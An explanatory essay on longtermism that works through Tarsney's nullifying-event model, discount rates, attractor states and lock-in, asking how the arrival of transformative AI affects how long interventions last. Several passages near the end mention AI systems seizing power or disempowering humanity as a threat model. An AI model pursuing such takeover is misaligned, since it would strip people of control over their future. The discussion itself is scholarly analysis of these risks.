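# Nullifying events, attractor states and how long the effects of present interventions last through the arrival of transformative AI

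## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

People who give to charity or appraise public projects have to estimate how long an action's benefits will last. Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models for this, some covering decades and others millions of years. Very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) complicates these models because it may arrive well before the effects of today's work run out.

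In late 2026, a hypothetical donor is considering a grant to a campaign for a ban on lead paint in a country without one. The campaigners expect the benefits to last fifty years. The donor has also read forecasts that AI may remake society within ten. If those forecasts are right, forty of the fifty years fall in a world that nobody can describe in much detail, and it is unclear what effect a paint law from 2027 would still have there.

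When transformative AI arrives, the grant's effect might disappear, because the new world would look the same with or without the campaign. The effect might also carry on as before. Or AI might help create a very stable order that keeps existing laws in force for centuries, in which case the ban could last many times longer than the campaigners estimated. In some models, an effect lasts until an outside event, called a nullifying event, cancels it. In others, it lasts if the world settles into an attractor state, a condition it tends to stay in for a very long time. The question is whether to model the arrival of AI as a nullifying event, as entry into an attractor state, as both or as neither.

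### Expected value and counterfactual difference

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3 (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*).

For the donor, suppose that each year of the ban is worth 100 units of whatever the donor cares about, and that the ban has a 50 per cent chance of passing if the grant goes ahead. It is tempting to write 0.5 × 50 years × 100 = 2,500 units. But the ban might have passed without the donor's money. If its chance without the grant was 30 per cent, the grant adds only 20 percentage points, and the sum becomes 0.2 × 50 × 100 = 1,000. This comparison with what would otherwise have happened gives the counterfactual difference, which is all that the donor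 is buying. (These figures, like every later figure for the grant, are illustrations.)

The comparison matters for time as well as for probability. Suppose that if the campaign fails, the country bans lead paint anyway twenty years later. From then on, the worlds with and without the grant are alike, so the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 × 100 = 400 units, even if the ban lasts a century. The donor therefore needs to know how long a ban lasts once it is in force and how long the country would otherwise have gone without one. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls these durations persistence and complement persistence.

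### Longtermism and washing out

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the long-term future go well. Greaves and colleagues defend the stronger view that, in many situations, the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the long-term future.

Their case depends on how long the effects last. They suppose a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity survives the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected 100 trillion future people. They then use Matheny's 2007 estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence could cut the risk of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion people at stake, that reduction saves an expected 50 million lives, at $400 each. If only the benefits within a single century counted, the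 same defence would look like poor value for money.

The usual objection is that nobody can foresee what an action will do over such spans, so its expected effects fade, or wash out. Tarsney gives several reasons to take this seriously. Expert forecasts of politics and economics sometimes do little better than chance, and accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Small errors about the present state of a complex system can grow into large ones. There are also very few historical examples of people correctly predicting the effects of their own actions centuries ahead. Tarsney acknowledges that this evidence is thinner than it sounds. He knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, and the expert predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected drift towards chance over about five years but stay significantly above it.

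Tarsney separates the worry that we cannot tell which actions would have lasting good effects from the worry that no available action would have them, however much we knew. On the second view, a reform is either soon undone or would have happened anyway. He finds the first worry much more plausible, since some differences can last a very long time. A corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years, and it would not have been there otherwise. But it does no one any good, and it is hard to find a difference that both lasts and matters.

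### A constant yearly hazard

The simplest way to put a number on this fading is to assume a constant yearly hazard, meaning the same probability each year that something ends the difference. At 2 per cent a year, 98 per cent of such differences last one year, about 96 per cent last two (0.98 × 0.98), and about 36 per cent last fifty. Modellers usually let the hazard act continuously instead of once a year. The probability of lasting t years at a yearly rate r is then e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. For fifty years at 2 per cent, rt is 1, so the probability is e^(−1), or about 0.37. Tarsney uses this expression for the chance that no nullifying event has happened by time t.

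The average duration under a constant hazard is 1/r, which is 50 years at 2 per cent. Only 37 per cent of differences last that long, and half are gone after about 35 years. The average is still 50 years because a minority last much longer, with around 14 per cent reaching a century. For the lead-paint grant, a 2 per cent hazard reduces the hoped-for 50 years to about 32 expected years (50 × (1 − 0.37)), and the grant's value from 1,000 units to about 630.

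Some organisations already include numbers of this kind in their discount rates, the yearly percentages by which they mark down future costs and benefits. GiveWell (2020), a charity evaluator, set out its 4 per cent rate in a rough internal note. Of that, 1.4 points represent the yearly chance that an unforeseen event or longer-term change stops the expected benefits from arriving. GiveWell applies the rate mainly to the income that people gain later in life from better health in childhood. British officials follow HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which includes 1.0 per cent a year for "catastrophic risk" in a total rate of 3.5 per cent. The 1.0 per cent also includes a small premium for systemic risk, so it is not purely a chance of cancellation.

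| Yearly hazard | Average duration | Survive 10 years | Survive 50 years | Survive 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (HM Treasury) | 100 years | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 1.4% (GiveWell) | 71 years | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 2.0% (the example above) | 50 years | 82% | 37% | 14% |

The durations and survival shares in the table are arithmetic from 1/r and e^(−rt), not figures from either organisation.

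Discounting for such a hazard is different from discounting for impatience. Someone who cares as much about a child in 2076 as about a child today should still discount a benefit promised for 2076 if it may never arrive. GiveWell gives no weight to any preference donors have for earlier benefits, and the Treasury counts impatience separately, at 0.5 per cent a year.

Over long periods, small changes in the rate have large effects. If the hazard were constant, a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving a billion years would correspond to a rate of about seven in a billion per year, some two million times lower than GiveWell's. The two rates do not contradict each other, because GiveWell's applies to income gains and the other to the survival of humanity. A small chance that humanity eventually becomes very safe would also produce the same 0.1 per cent, even if the risk of extinction is much higher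 now.

The constant rate is a strong assumption. It implies that a ban that has stood for forty years runs the same risk next year as a new one. A constant rate poorly describes a danger concentrated in a particular decade, which is how the donor's reading presents AI. When GiveWell's researcher chose 1.4 per cent, the events he had in mind included "major changes in economic structure". *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that transformative AI is such a change and that the figure is much too low.

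### What counts as transformative AI

The term comes with a definition from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it fits any one of these descriptions:

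- It could do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at a cost similar to that of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

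Karnofsky wanted the term "transformative AI" to cover systems that lack many human abilities, as long as their effect on the world is large enough. In 2016 he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that such AI would arrive by 2036, about when the donor's ten years end.

The bar for transformative AI is higher than people tend to assume. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI, in their usage, would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Only radically transformative AI, the level closest to Karnofsky's meaning, would match the agricultural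 or industrial revolution.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also make "practically irreversible change" part of the definition at every level. A change counts as practically irreversible if no group could undo it, given the will, the knowledge and the resources. A later definition, in *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, likewise requires irreversible changes that affect all of society.

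If AI's changes are irreversible by definition, then its arrival must begin a lasting condition, and no evidence about laws or institutions could count against that. Karnofsky's detailed definition doesn't require permanence, although he did describe the two historical revolutions as permanent changes. AI could pass his test about jobs and wages on the day the systems exist, whether or not the society that followed proved stable. A donor who interprets a forecast made under his definition using Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's therefore adds a claim about permanence that the forecaster never made.

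Even if nobody could reverse the transition, the lead-paint ban might or might not survive it. No one could have undone the industrial revolution as a whole, but that does not tell us which older laws and customs survived it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level also includes AI that reverses trends people had thought irreversible, so their definition allows for upheaval as well as permanence. It is safer to use "transformative" to describe only the size of the change. Transformative AI is then AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more, and the AI transition is the period in which that change happens.

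### Erasing earlier effects and preserving later ones

Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The wind blows the ball around the turf, so a nudge soon stops affecting where it lies. If the ball drops into a hole, it stays there, so a nudge near the edge of a hole can matter for a very long time.

Their picture can be extended to include an event that erases the effect of every earlier nudge, however well aimed. Someone picks up the ball and sets it down on a spot chosen without regard to where it was. The ball may then be back on open turf, free to roll again. Falling into a hole instead preserves whatever position the ball has reached. Both can happen together if the person drops the ball straight into a hole.

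AI could plausibly do any of this. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, write that important aspects of the world could become "locked in" for an extremely long time, for instance because AI helps a totalitarian regime hold on to power. They also mention that AI-assisted science could eliminate all disease, which would be a lasting improvement but would also wipe out much of the difference between a country that had run a good health programme and one that had not. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise expect that AI could either erase or strengthen the inequalities that colonialism left behind.

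The grant's value differs greatly between these possibilities. Suppose AI arrives in year ten and ordinary hazards don't end the ban first. If AI's arrival erases the difference the ban makes, the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 × 100 = 200 units. If the ban lasts fifty years, as the campaigners hoped, the grant is worth 1,000. If AI locks in existing laws for five hundred years, the grant is worth 10,000.

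The last figure is correct only if a country without the ban would have stayed without it for the same five hundred years. If the new order would have banned lead paint everywhere anyway, the donor's ban survives but still stops making a difference in year ten.

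## Tarsney's model of nullifying events

Persistence and complement persistence are part of a general model that Tarsney published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2023. It covers any action that tries to put the world into a better state when it would otherwise have been in a worse one. He calls the better state S and its absence not-S. The action's expected value depends on four factors. Two of them are the durations of S and of not-S. The others are importance and tractability:

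- Importance is how much better it is for the world to be in S than in not-S at a given time.
- Tractability is how far the action can raise the probability that the world is in S at some later time.

For the lead-paint grant, importance is the 100 units a year and tractability is the 20 percentage points.

Some long-term plans don't fit this form. If a reform brings economic growth forward by ten years, people are a little richer at every later date, but the reform hasn't moved the world into a state it would otherwise have stayed out of. Tarsney leaves such plans aside. He concentrates on the two durations because doubts about them count only against long-term projects, while doubts about the other two factors apply just as much to short-term ones. If philanthropists rarely manage to change anything, for example, that is as much a problem for a charity that hands out bed nets as for one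 that works on the distant future.

### What makes an event nullifying

An event nullifies an action when the state of the world afterwards no longer depends on whether the action succeeded. Tarsney distinguishes negative events, which put the world into not-S, from positive events, which put it into S. In his main example, S is the existence of an intelligent civilisation somewhere in the part of the universe reachable from Earth. A negative event would then be a self-destructive war or a lethal pathogen, and a positive event would be the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth after humans died out, or the arrival of a civilisation from elsewhere.

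A positive event can pass unnoticed. If the country would have banned lead paint on its own after twenty years, nothing visible happens in that year, because the donor's ban is already in place.

Tarsney calls these events "exogenous", meaning that their probability is the same whichever option the agent chooses. They need not come from outside society, so a war that a civilisation starts against itself can be exogenous. An exogenous event isn't necessarily nullifying. A banking crisis, for example, may be just as likely with the grant as without it, and still leave the ban in place.

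### Why the two rates add

In the model, r is the expected number of nullifying events per year, counting both kinds. The lead-paint case shows why the two rates add. Suppose that a country with a ban repeals it at a yearly rate a, and that a country without one adopts it at a yearly rate b. Let P be the probability that a ban is in force. Repeal lowers P at the rate a × P, and adoption raises it at the rate b × (1 − P), so

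dP/dt = b − (a + b) × P

The equation is the same with and without the grant. Only the starting value of P differs. Let D be the probability of a ban with the grant minus the probability without it. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the b that stands alone and leaves

dD/dt = −(a + b) × D, so D(t) = D(0) × e^(−(a + b)t)

The difference therefore fades at the rate r = a + b. If bans are repealed at 1 per cent a year and adopted at 5 per cent, the average ban lasts 100 years, but the difference the grant makes lasts only about 17 years on average (1/0.06). The grant is then worth about 330 units. In the long run, the chance of a ban approaches five in six with or without the grant.

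The faster of the two rates has more effect on how long the difference lasts. Even if nobody could ever repeal the ban, the difference would last only 20 years on average, because the country would have taken that long on average to adopt a ban by itself. Campaigners who work only on making a law hard to repeal may therefore do little to make its effect last longer.

### The model for an Earth-bound civilisation

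Tarsney imagines a philanthropic organisation with $1 million to spend on either public health programmes in poor countries (N) or research on pandemics that might destroy civilisation (L). He values N at 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. The figure comes from GiveWell's 2021 estimate that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, with 30 QALYs for each life saved. He calls 10,000 QALYs one "valon", so L is the better choice if its expected value is above 1 valon.

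L is meant to pay off in the far future, which Tarsney starts 1,000 years from now, in 3022. Time t counts from that date. If humanity never settles other star systems, the formula is

EV(L) = p × ve × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = tf

Here p is the amount by which the $1 million raises the probability that a civilisation exists in 3022, and ve is the yearly value of having one on Earth. The term e^(−rt) is again the chance that no nullifying event has happened yet. Tarsney calls this the steady state model, because the yearly value stays the same for as long as S holds.

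He bases p on his view that people could raise the probability of civilisation's survival by at least one percentage point if everyone devoted all their working time to it for a thousand years. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10^16 hours over that period. A $1 million grant buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so p is two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10^−14. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic, mainly because the first dollars spent on a neglected problem usually do more good than the average dollar.

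Tarsney sets ve at 6 billion QALYs a year (6 × 10^5 valons), roughly what he estimates the world produces now. He sets tf, the date after which no difference remains, at 500 million years, about the earliest the Sun might make the Earth uninhabitable.

The integral equals (1 − e^(−r × tf))/r. Unless r is extremely small, this is close to 1/r, the average wait for a nullifying event, so L is worth about p × ve/r valons. Since p × ve is 1.2 × 10^−8, L is worth more than the health programmes only if r is below about 1.2 × 10^−8 a year, or one event every 83 million years on average.

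### Adding space settlement

The cubic growth model adds the value of other star systems. Tarsney supposes that settlers spread outwards from Earth in all directions at a constant average speed. The volume they occupy, and with it the number of stars, grows with the cube of time:

EV(L) = p × ∫ (ve + vs × n((t − tl) × s)) × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = tf

The function n(x) gives the number of stars within x light years of Earth. Up to 130,000 light years, which covers essentially all of the Milky Way, it equals (4/3)πx³ × dg, where dg is the density of stars in that region. Beyond that, it equals the Milky Way's 200 billion stars plus the stars farther out, at the far lower density ds.

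| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Rise in the probability of a civilisation in 3022 | 2 × 10^−14 |
| ve | Yearly value on Earth of S over not-S | 6 × 10^5 valons |
| vs | Yearly value of S over not-S per settled star | 3 × 10^4 valons |
| tf | Date after which no difference remains | 10^14 years (last stars burn out) |
| tl | Start of settlement, counted from 3022 | 0 |
| s | Speed of settlement | one tenth of the speed of light |
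| dg | Stars per cubic light year within 130,000 light years | 2.2 × 10^−5 |
| ds | Stars per cubic light year beyond that | 2.9 × 10^−10 |
| r | Nullifying events per year | left open |

The value for vs corresponds to 300 million people around the average star, whose lives are about as good as happy lives today. Tarsney calls this the "Space Opera" scenario. In his "Dyson Spheres" scenario, settlers build computers around each star and use its energy to simulate minds, and vs rises to 10^20 valons.

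Tarsney leaves r, the annual rate of nullifying events, open because its components are hard to estimate. He thinks the far-future rate of catastrophes that end civilisation is unlikely to exceed 10^−2 a year. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows, an even chance that humanity does not survive a century, is equivalent to about 0.7 per cent a year. The rate of positive events depends partly on how often civilisations arise elsewhere, for which plausible estimates span more than 200 orders of magnitude. He assumes that replacements for humanity appear at a rate no higher than 10^−6 a year. He sees no clear reason to rule out an r of 10^−20 or less.

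### Results

If humanity settles space, L beats the health programmes when r is below about 1.35 × 10^−4 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Tarsney places this threshold towards the high end of plausible long-run rates, so L looks like the better choice, though not by an obvious margin. The Earth-bound threshold of 1.2 × 10^−8 is about 11,000 times lower. He doubts that a civilisation on one planet could have a rate that low, since the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone exceed it.

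| r per year | Average wait for an event | L with settlement (valons) | L without settlement (valons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10^−3 | 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10^−4 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10^−6 | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 10^−8 | 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |
| 10^−10 | 10 billion years | 4.4 × 10^19 | 5.9 |

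The settlement column rises so steeply because L's value is nearly proportional to 1/r⁴ over much of the range, so a tenfold fall in r raises it about 10,000-fold. Between r = 10^−4 and r = 10^−5, for instance, it goes from 3.3 valons to 33,000. The exponent is four because the number of stars grows as t³, and the integral of t³ × e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. A lower rate gives the settlers more time, and each additional year is worth more than the last because they have reached more stars.

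The pattern doesn't hold at every value of r. When r is high, a nullifying event usually comes before the settlers get far, so most of the value comes from Earth and a tenfold fall in r raises it only tenfold. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers fill the Milky Way in 1.3 million years and then find few new stars for a long time, so the value rises only about thirtyfold as r falls from 10^−6 to 10^−7.

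These thresholds depend heavily on Tarsney's deliberately low figure for p. In the Earth-bound model, what $1 million can achieve matters as much as how often nullifying events happen. Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which implies that $1 million could cut extinction risk by 10^−7, five million times his own figure. If that is right and nothing else changes, the Earth-bound threshold becomes 0.06 a year (arithmetic from his formula), well above any rate he considers plausible. In a less extreme case, Tarsney sets p at 10^−10 and assumes a future civilisation that produces a hundred times as much value as today's. The threshold is then 0.006 a year, and he thinks even a planetary civilisation could realistically stay below that.

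In Tarsney's model, 99 per cent of L's value arrives within about a million years if r = 10^−5. He suggests that people who care about the long term should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions, though he admits that this would not hold for very low values of r.

### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows r, and using its average understates how long the difference can be expected to last. Suppose the donor thinks that nullifying events come at either 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year, with equal probability. At the average rate of 1.05 per cent, the difference would last about 95 years. But the two rates imply durations of 50 and 1,000 years, which average 525 years.

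The effective yearly hazard in this illustration also falls with time:

| Years without a nullifying event | Effective yearly hazard |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 50 | 0.63% |
| 100 | 0.35% |
| 200 | 0.14% |

If no event has happened for 200 years, the rate is probably the low one. Tarsney makes the same point in general terms, arguing that the timing of the first nullifying event is what matters and that a long stretch without one favours the hypotheses on which such events are rare. In the very long run, the effective discount rate approaches the lowest rate the donor considers possible. The true rate stays fixed throughout, and only the probabilities assigned to the possible rates change. A change in the world, such as the arrival of AI, might raise or lower the true rate itself.

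To include this uncertainty in his results, Tarsney could have drawn up a full probability distribution for every parameter. He thinks that would take too much guesswork, since the extreme ends of the distributions would determine the answer. Instead he asks how little credence a reasonable person could give to the hypotheses that favour L. He settles on these minimum levels:

- one in a thousand that humanity eventually settles the stars
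- one in a thousand, given settlement, that r is 10^−6 a year or lower
- one in a hundred, given settlement, that settlers travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light or faster
- one in a million, given settlement, that each star yields at least the Dyson Spheres value

All the remaining probability goes to the Earth-bound model with r at 10^−3, where L is nearly worthless. With only the minimum credence in settlement added, L is worth about 0.00001 valons, too little to change the verdict. Adding the one-in-a-thousand chance of a low r raises that to 47 valons. Adding the Dyson Spheres scenario instead gives 1,110, and all four together give about 160 billion. These are lower bounds, so on this reasoning L is easily the better option even for someone almost certain that the future will be small or unstable.

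The exercise depends on the minimum levels. One of the journal's reviewers told Tarsney that the probability of the Dyson Spheres scenario might be as small as 10^−1000. Tarsney finds that overconfident, but accepts that the choice of minimum levels is partly subjective.

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, who criticised a draft of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, pointed out that the value per star can be negative, for instance if settlers take factory farming with them or fill their computers with suffering minds. Tarsney assumes in a footnote that, outside the Dyson Spheres scenario, the expected value per star is not below zero. Friedman and colleagues calculate that a version of the Dyson Spheres scenario filled with suffering would make this expected value negative even if that version were only 10^−14 times as likely as the pleasant Space Opera. They still think that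 the good extremes probably outweigh the bad and that Tarsney's conclusion stands. But once negative values are allowed, the calculation needs a judgement about whether the distant future will be good, which his minimum credences do not include.

### Relying on tiny probabilities

A one-in-a-thousand credence in settlement and a one-in-a-million credence in Dyson Spheres combine to one in a billion, and the $1 million has only a 2 × 10^−14 chance of making a difference to begin with. Many philosophers distrust expected-value reasoning that depends on tiny probabilities of vast payoffs. They call this reliance "fanaticism" and such choices Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward should lead us to believe in God.

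Tarsney proposes a rough test for how Pascalian a choice is. One discards the very best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and recalculates their expected values. The less one has to discard before the choice changes, the more Pascalian it is. With his cautious figures, L's advantage could disappear after discarding a probability of around 10^−18. Someone who puts p near 10^−7, and thinks that settlement, low r and huge populations are each more likely than not, might have to discard a probability of 10^−8 or more. Tarsney finds it reasonable to worry about fanaticism, but doesn't decide at what point expected-value reasoning stops being trustworthy.

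Friedman and colleagues argue that the model's result would persuade only readers with an oddly specific attitude to tiny probabilities. Readers who refuse to act on such probabilities will reject the result, while those willing to act on any probability, however small, must also take seriously a stranger who claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward for a small sum. Such cases would then dominate every calculation about space settlement. They also compare Tarsney's figure with one from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that nobody could reliably calculate whether $30 million makes an apocalypse 0.0001 per cent less likely. Tarsney's probability per dollar is almost two million times smaller.

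This criticism applies most strongly to the cautious version of the model. With p at 10^−7, the Earth-bound model favours L even without counting settlement or simulated minds, and the only tiny probability left is p itself. The lead-paint grant doesn't have this problem, since its chance of making a difference is one in five. The problem could arise if the donor gave a small probability to AI keeping existing laws in force for millions of years and let that possibility dominate the estimate.

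### Three simplifications that matter for AI

Tarsney's model counts nullifying events only from the year 3022, so if transformative AI arrives this century, the whole AI transition happens before the count begins. Friedman and colleagues object that the model in effect assumes a thousand years of persistence, which nobody who doubts persistence would accept.

They are partly right. Tarsney defines p as a change in the probability that S holds in 3022, so any fading before that date belongs in p, and a sceptic can choose a smaller number. But the estimate of p starts from a guess about what all of humanity could achieve in a thousand years and includes no rate of nullifying events. Leaving out that rate can make p far too large. If the donor's 20 percentage points faded at 2 per cent a year for a thousand years, only 4 × 10^−10 would remain. To apply the model to AI, one has to start it today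 and apply r from the beginning.

Tarsney also keeps r constant, though he knows that many people believe we live in a "time of perils", a period of unusually high risk that will pass. Thornley points out in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, that the late start makes a constant rate compatible with that belief, because the perils may be over by 3022. Tarsney is not convinced that risk will fall, because the dangers that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago and new technology may bring others. If the model started today, however, a constant rate would treat the decade in which AI arrives like any other.

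Finally, the model assumes that S either holds or does not. Tarsney considers this reasonable because one effect of an action usually matters far more than the others. But the model cannot represent a ban that formally remains in place while enforcement weakens. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, a campaigner teaches a generation of leaders how to defuse nuclear crises, and the lesson fades as those leaders retire, without any single event cancelling it.

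The value of S can change too. Tarsney worries that a large civilisation might last for a very long time while its institutions and morals drift between good and bad. Ensuring that it exists would then make a lasting difference with an expected value close to zero. He doubts that the expected value would be so low, because the good and bad periods would have to cancel almost exactly, but he thinks the possibility deserves more study.

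### Are reforms easier to undo than extinction?

Because r has such a large effect, Tarsney concludes that people who want to influence the far future should look for states that last and whose absence would also last. He suggests that this favours reducing the risk of extinction over reforming institutions or changing social values. Later generations can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. In the model, both the loss rate and the gain rate are higher for a reform than for the survival of civilisation.

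He offers this as an intuition and gives no estimate of r for any reform. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) add some support in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, where they write that each risk of human extinction comes with a clear "lock-in" mechanism, whereas most other ways of improving the far future depend on speculative reasoning about long chains of causes. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* is more sceptical about long-term effects generally. Harris's digest of that paper, *Summary*, lists "rapid diminution", the possibility that our actions don't have persistent effects, as one of the limits Thorstad describes.

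Tarsney also allows that some features of institutions or values might have several stable forms and become very hard to change after a certain time. A constitution might last if it is strong enough to resist a passing majority of bad actors and flexible enough to adapt, and the values of some religions have lasted for a very long time. But he doubts that we know enough to identify such cases in advance.

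Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, challenges the comparison from both directions. Extinction may be less permanent than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, the essay puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation above 50 per cent. If none did, it puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. These are positive nullifying events in Tarsney's sense, and Forethought suggests that they could lower the value of reducing extinction risk by, for example, 75 per cent.

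This correction is small compared with the differences in r at issue. A 50 per cent chance over 500 million years corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.4 × 10^−9 a year. If a country would adopt a reform without intervention at a rate of 1 per cent a year, that rate is about seven million times higher. Even allowing for replacement civilisations, the effects of preventing extinction would therefore be nullified at a far lower rate than those of an ordinary reform.

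Forethought raises a stronger objection, which concerns AI takeover. If AI systems killed or disempowered humanity, they would probably build a civilisation of their own. Tarsney's S, read literally, would still hold, because an intelligent civilisation would still exist. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future must therefore think that a human civilisation would be better than an AI one. Forethought sees no strong reason to make that judgement but refuse to compare, say, a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. On this view, trying to improve a future civilisation is as legitimate as trying to ensure that one exists.

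The other part of the reply is that reforms may become much harder to undo. Forethought argues that past upheaval is a poor guide because rulers have always died and have never been able to fix their successors' values. Advanced AI could remove both obstacles, for example by enforcing a constitution indefinitely. If so, r for a law or a moral norm could fall to a tiny fraction of its present value. Until then the ordinary rates still apply, so a reform has to survive, and keep making a difference, until a mechanism exists to preserve it.

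## Attractor states and lock-in

A mechanism that could preserve a reform indefinitely would put the world into a state it hardly ever leaves. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill build a general argument on such states in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). Their 2019 working paper of the same title used the term "attractor state". The 2021 revision uses "persistent state" instead, and changes the definition and some of the examples.

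Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection that the effects of our choices wash out over time. They accept it for many choices, such as whether to click one's fingers. Even a trivial act may have effects that last forever, since crossing a road a moment later can change who is eventually born. But nobody can tell beforehand whether such changes will be good or bad, so they don't affect the act's expected value. To show that the objection fails for society as a whole, Greaves and MacAskill need to find only one option whose large expected benefits don't fade.

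Their method starts with every state the world could be in at a single moment, down to the smallest detail. History is a path through this space of possible states. A persistent state is a subset of the space in which the world, if it is there now, can expect to remain for an extremely long time. An action's effects will last if four conditions hold:

- There are at least two persistent states, and they differ greatly in value.
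- The world is not yet in any of them.
- It might settle into one of them in the foreseeable future.
- Something we can do now changes the probability that it settles into a better one.

Greaves and MacAskill point out that the conclusion follows almost from the definition. It is an empirical question whether the real world contains attractor states and whether anyone can influence which one it enters.

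### Extinction and the other candidates

Extinction is their clearest case, because humans would be very unlikely to evolve again. They also count humanity's survival as a persistent state, though it fits the second condition awkwardly. The world is already in that state, so preventing extinction means keeping it there.

Greaves and MacAskill compare bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000 (0.025 lives per $100), with several ways of reducing the risk. The result depends on how many future people they expect. Their main estimate is 10^24. A low estimate of 10^18 corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, with no chance of anything larger. The smallest, 10^14, assumes humanity stays on Earth for about a million years.

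| Lives saved per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past survey of large asteroids | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate, work on AI is the only work still needing funding that beats bed nets, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume that there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes.

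People who don't think it matters whether future generations exist may not care much about extinction, so Greaves and MacAskill also look for persistent states in which humanity survives. In their 2019 paper, they propose three: a damaged climate, a world government and a world shaped by advanced AI. In a footnote, they doubt the climate case because the main harm might be a costly period of adaptation that eventually ends.

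A world government might last because it would have no rival states to compete with. Its founders could write its constitution to suit their own interests, and later generations would have to live with it. Greaves and MacAskill suppose a 1 per cent chance of a transition to such a government in the next century. They also suppose that $1 billion of grants could raise average well-being under it by 0.1 per cent, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the improvement lasts until the end of civilisation. If there are 10^15 future lives, a $10,000 donation would then do as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with about three if it were spent on bed nets. But they chose the figure for the chance that the effect lasts, which is the point in dispute, as an illustration.

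The 2021 version drops the climate example and moves world government to a footnote. It discusses two dangers, both from AI far more capable than humans. Such a system might take power for itself, or an authoritarian leader might use one to make an ideology permanent.

### Three meanings of "locked in"

In ordinary speech, a locked-in state is one that nobody can leave. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "practically irreversible" change is close to this meaning. The ordinary standard is demanding, since even human extinction might not meet it if another species could rebuild civilisation.

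An attractor state only has to be hard to leave. In the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, the world "tends to remain" in such a state once it enters, while in the 2021 version the expected time it stays there must be extremely long. Suppose a new constitution has a 99 per cent chance of being fragile, with a 2 per cent yearly risk of collapse, and a 1 per cent chance of being so robust that its yearly risk is one in a million. It has an 86 per cent chance of collapsing within a century, but its expected duration is about 10,000 years. If that counts as extremely long, the constitution is a persistent state by the 2021 definition, although the world does not tend to remain in it.

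*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines stability and lock-in separately. A feature of the world is very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This is the probability that an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours would give. The constitution above is therefore 1 per cent likely to be very stable.

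Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a change in how uncertain a feature's long-run outcome is. Before the time of lock-in, the outcome is notably uncertain. Afterwards, far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. Their examples include human extinction and a wave of space settlement in which independent groups set off in different directions, making global coordination permanently impossible.

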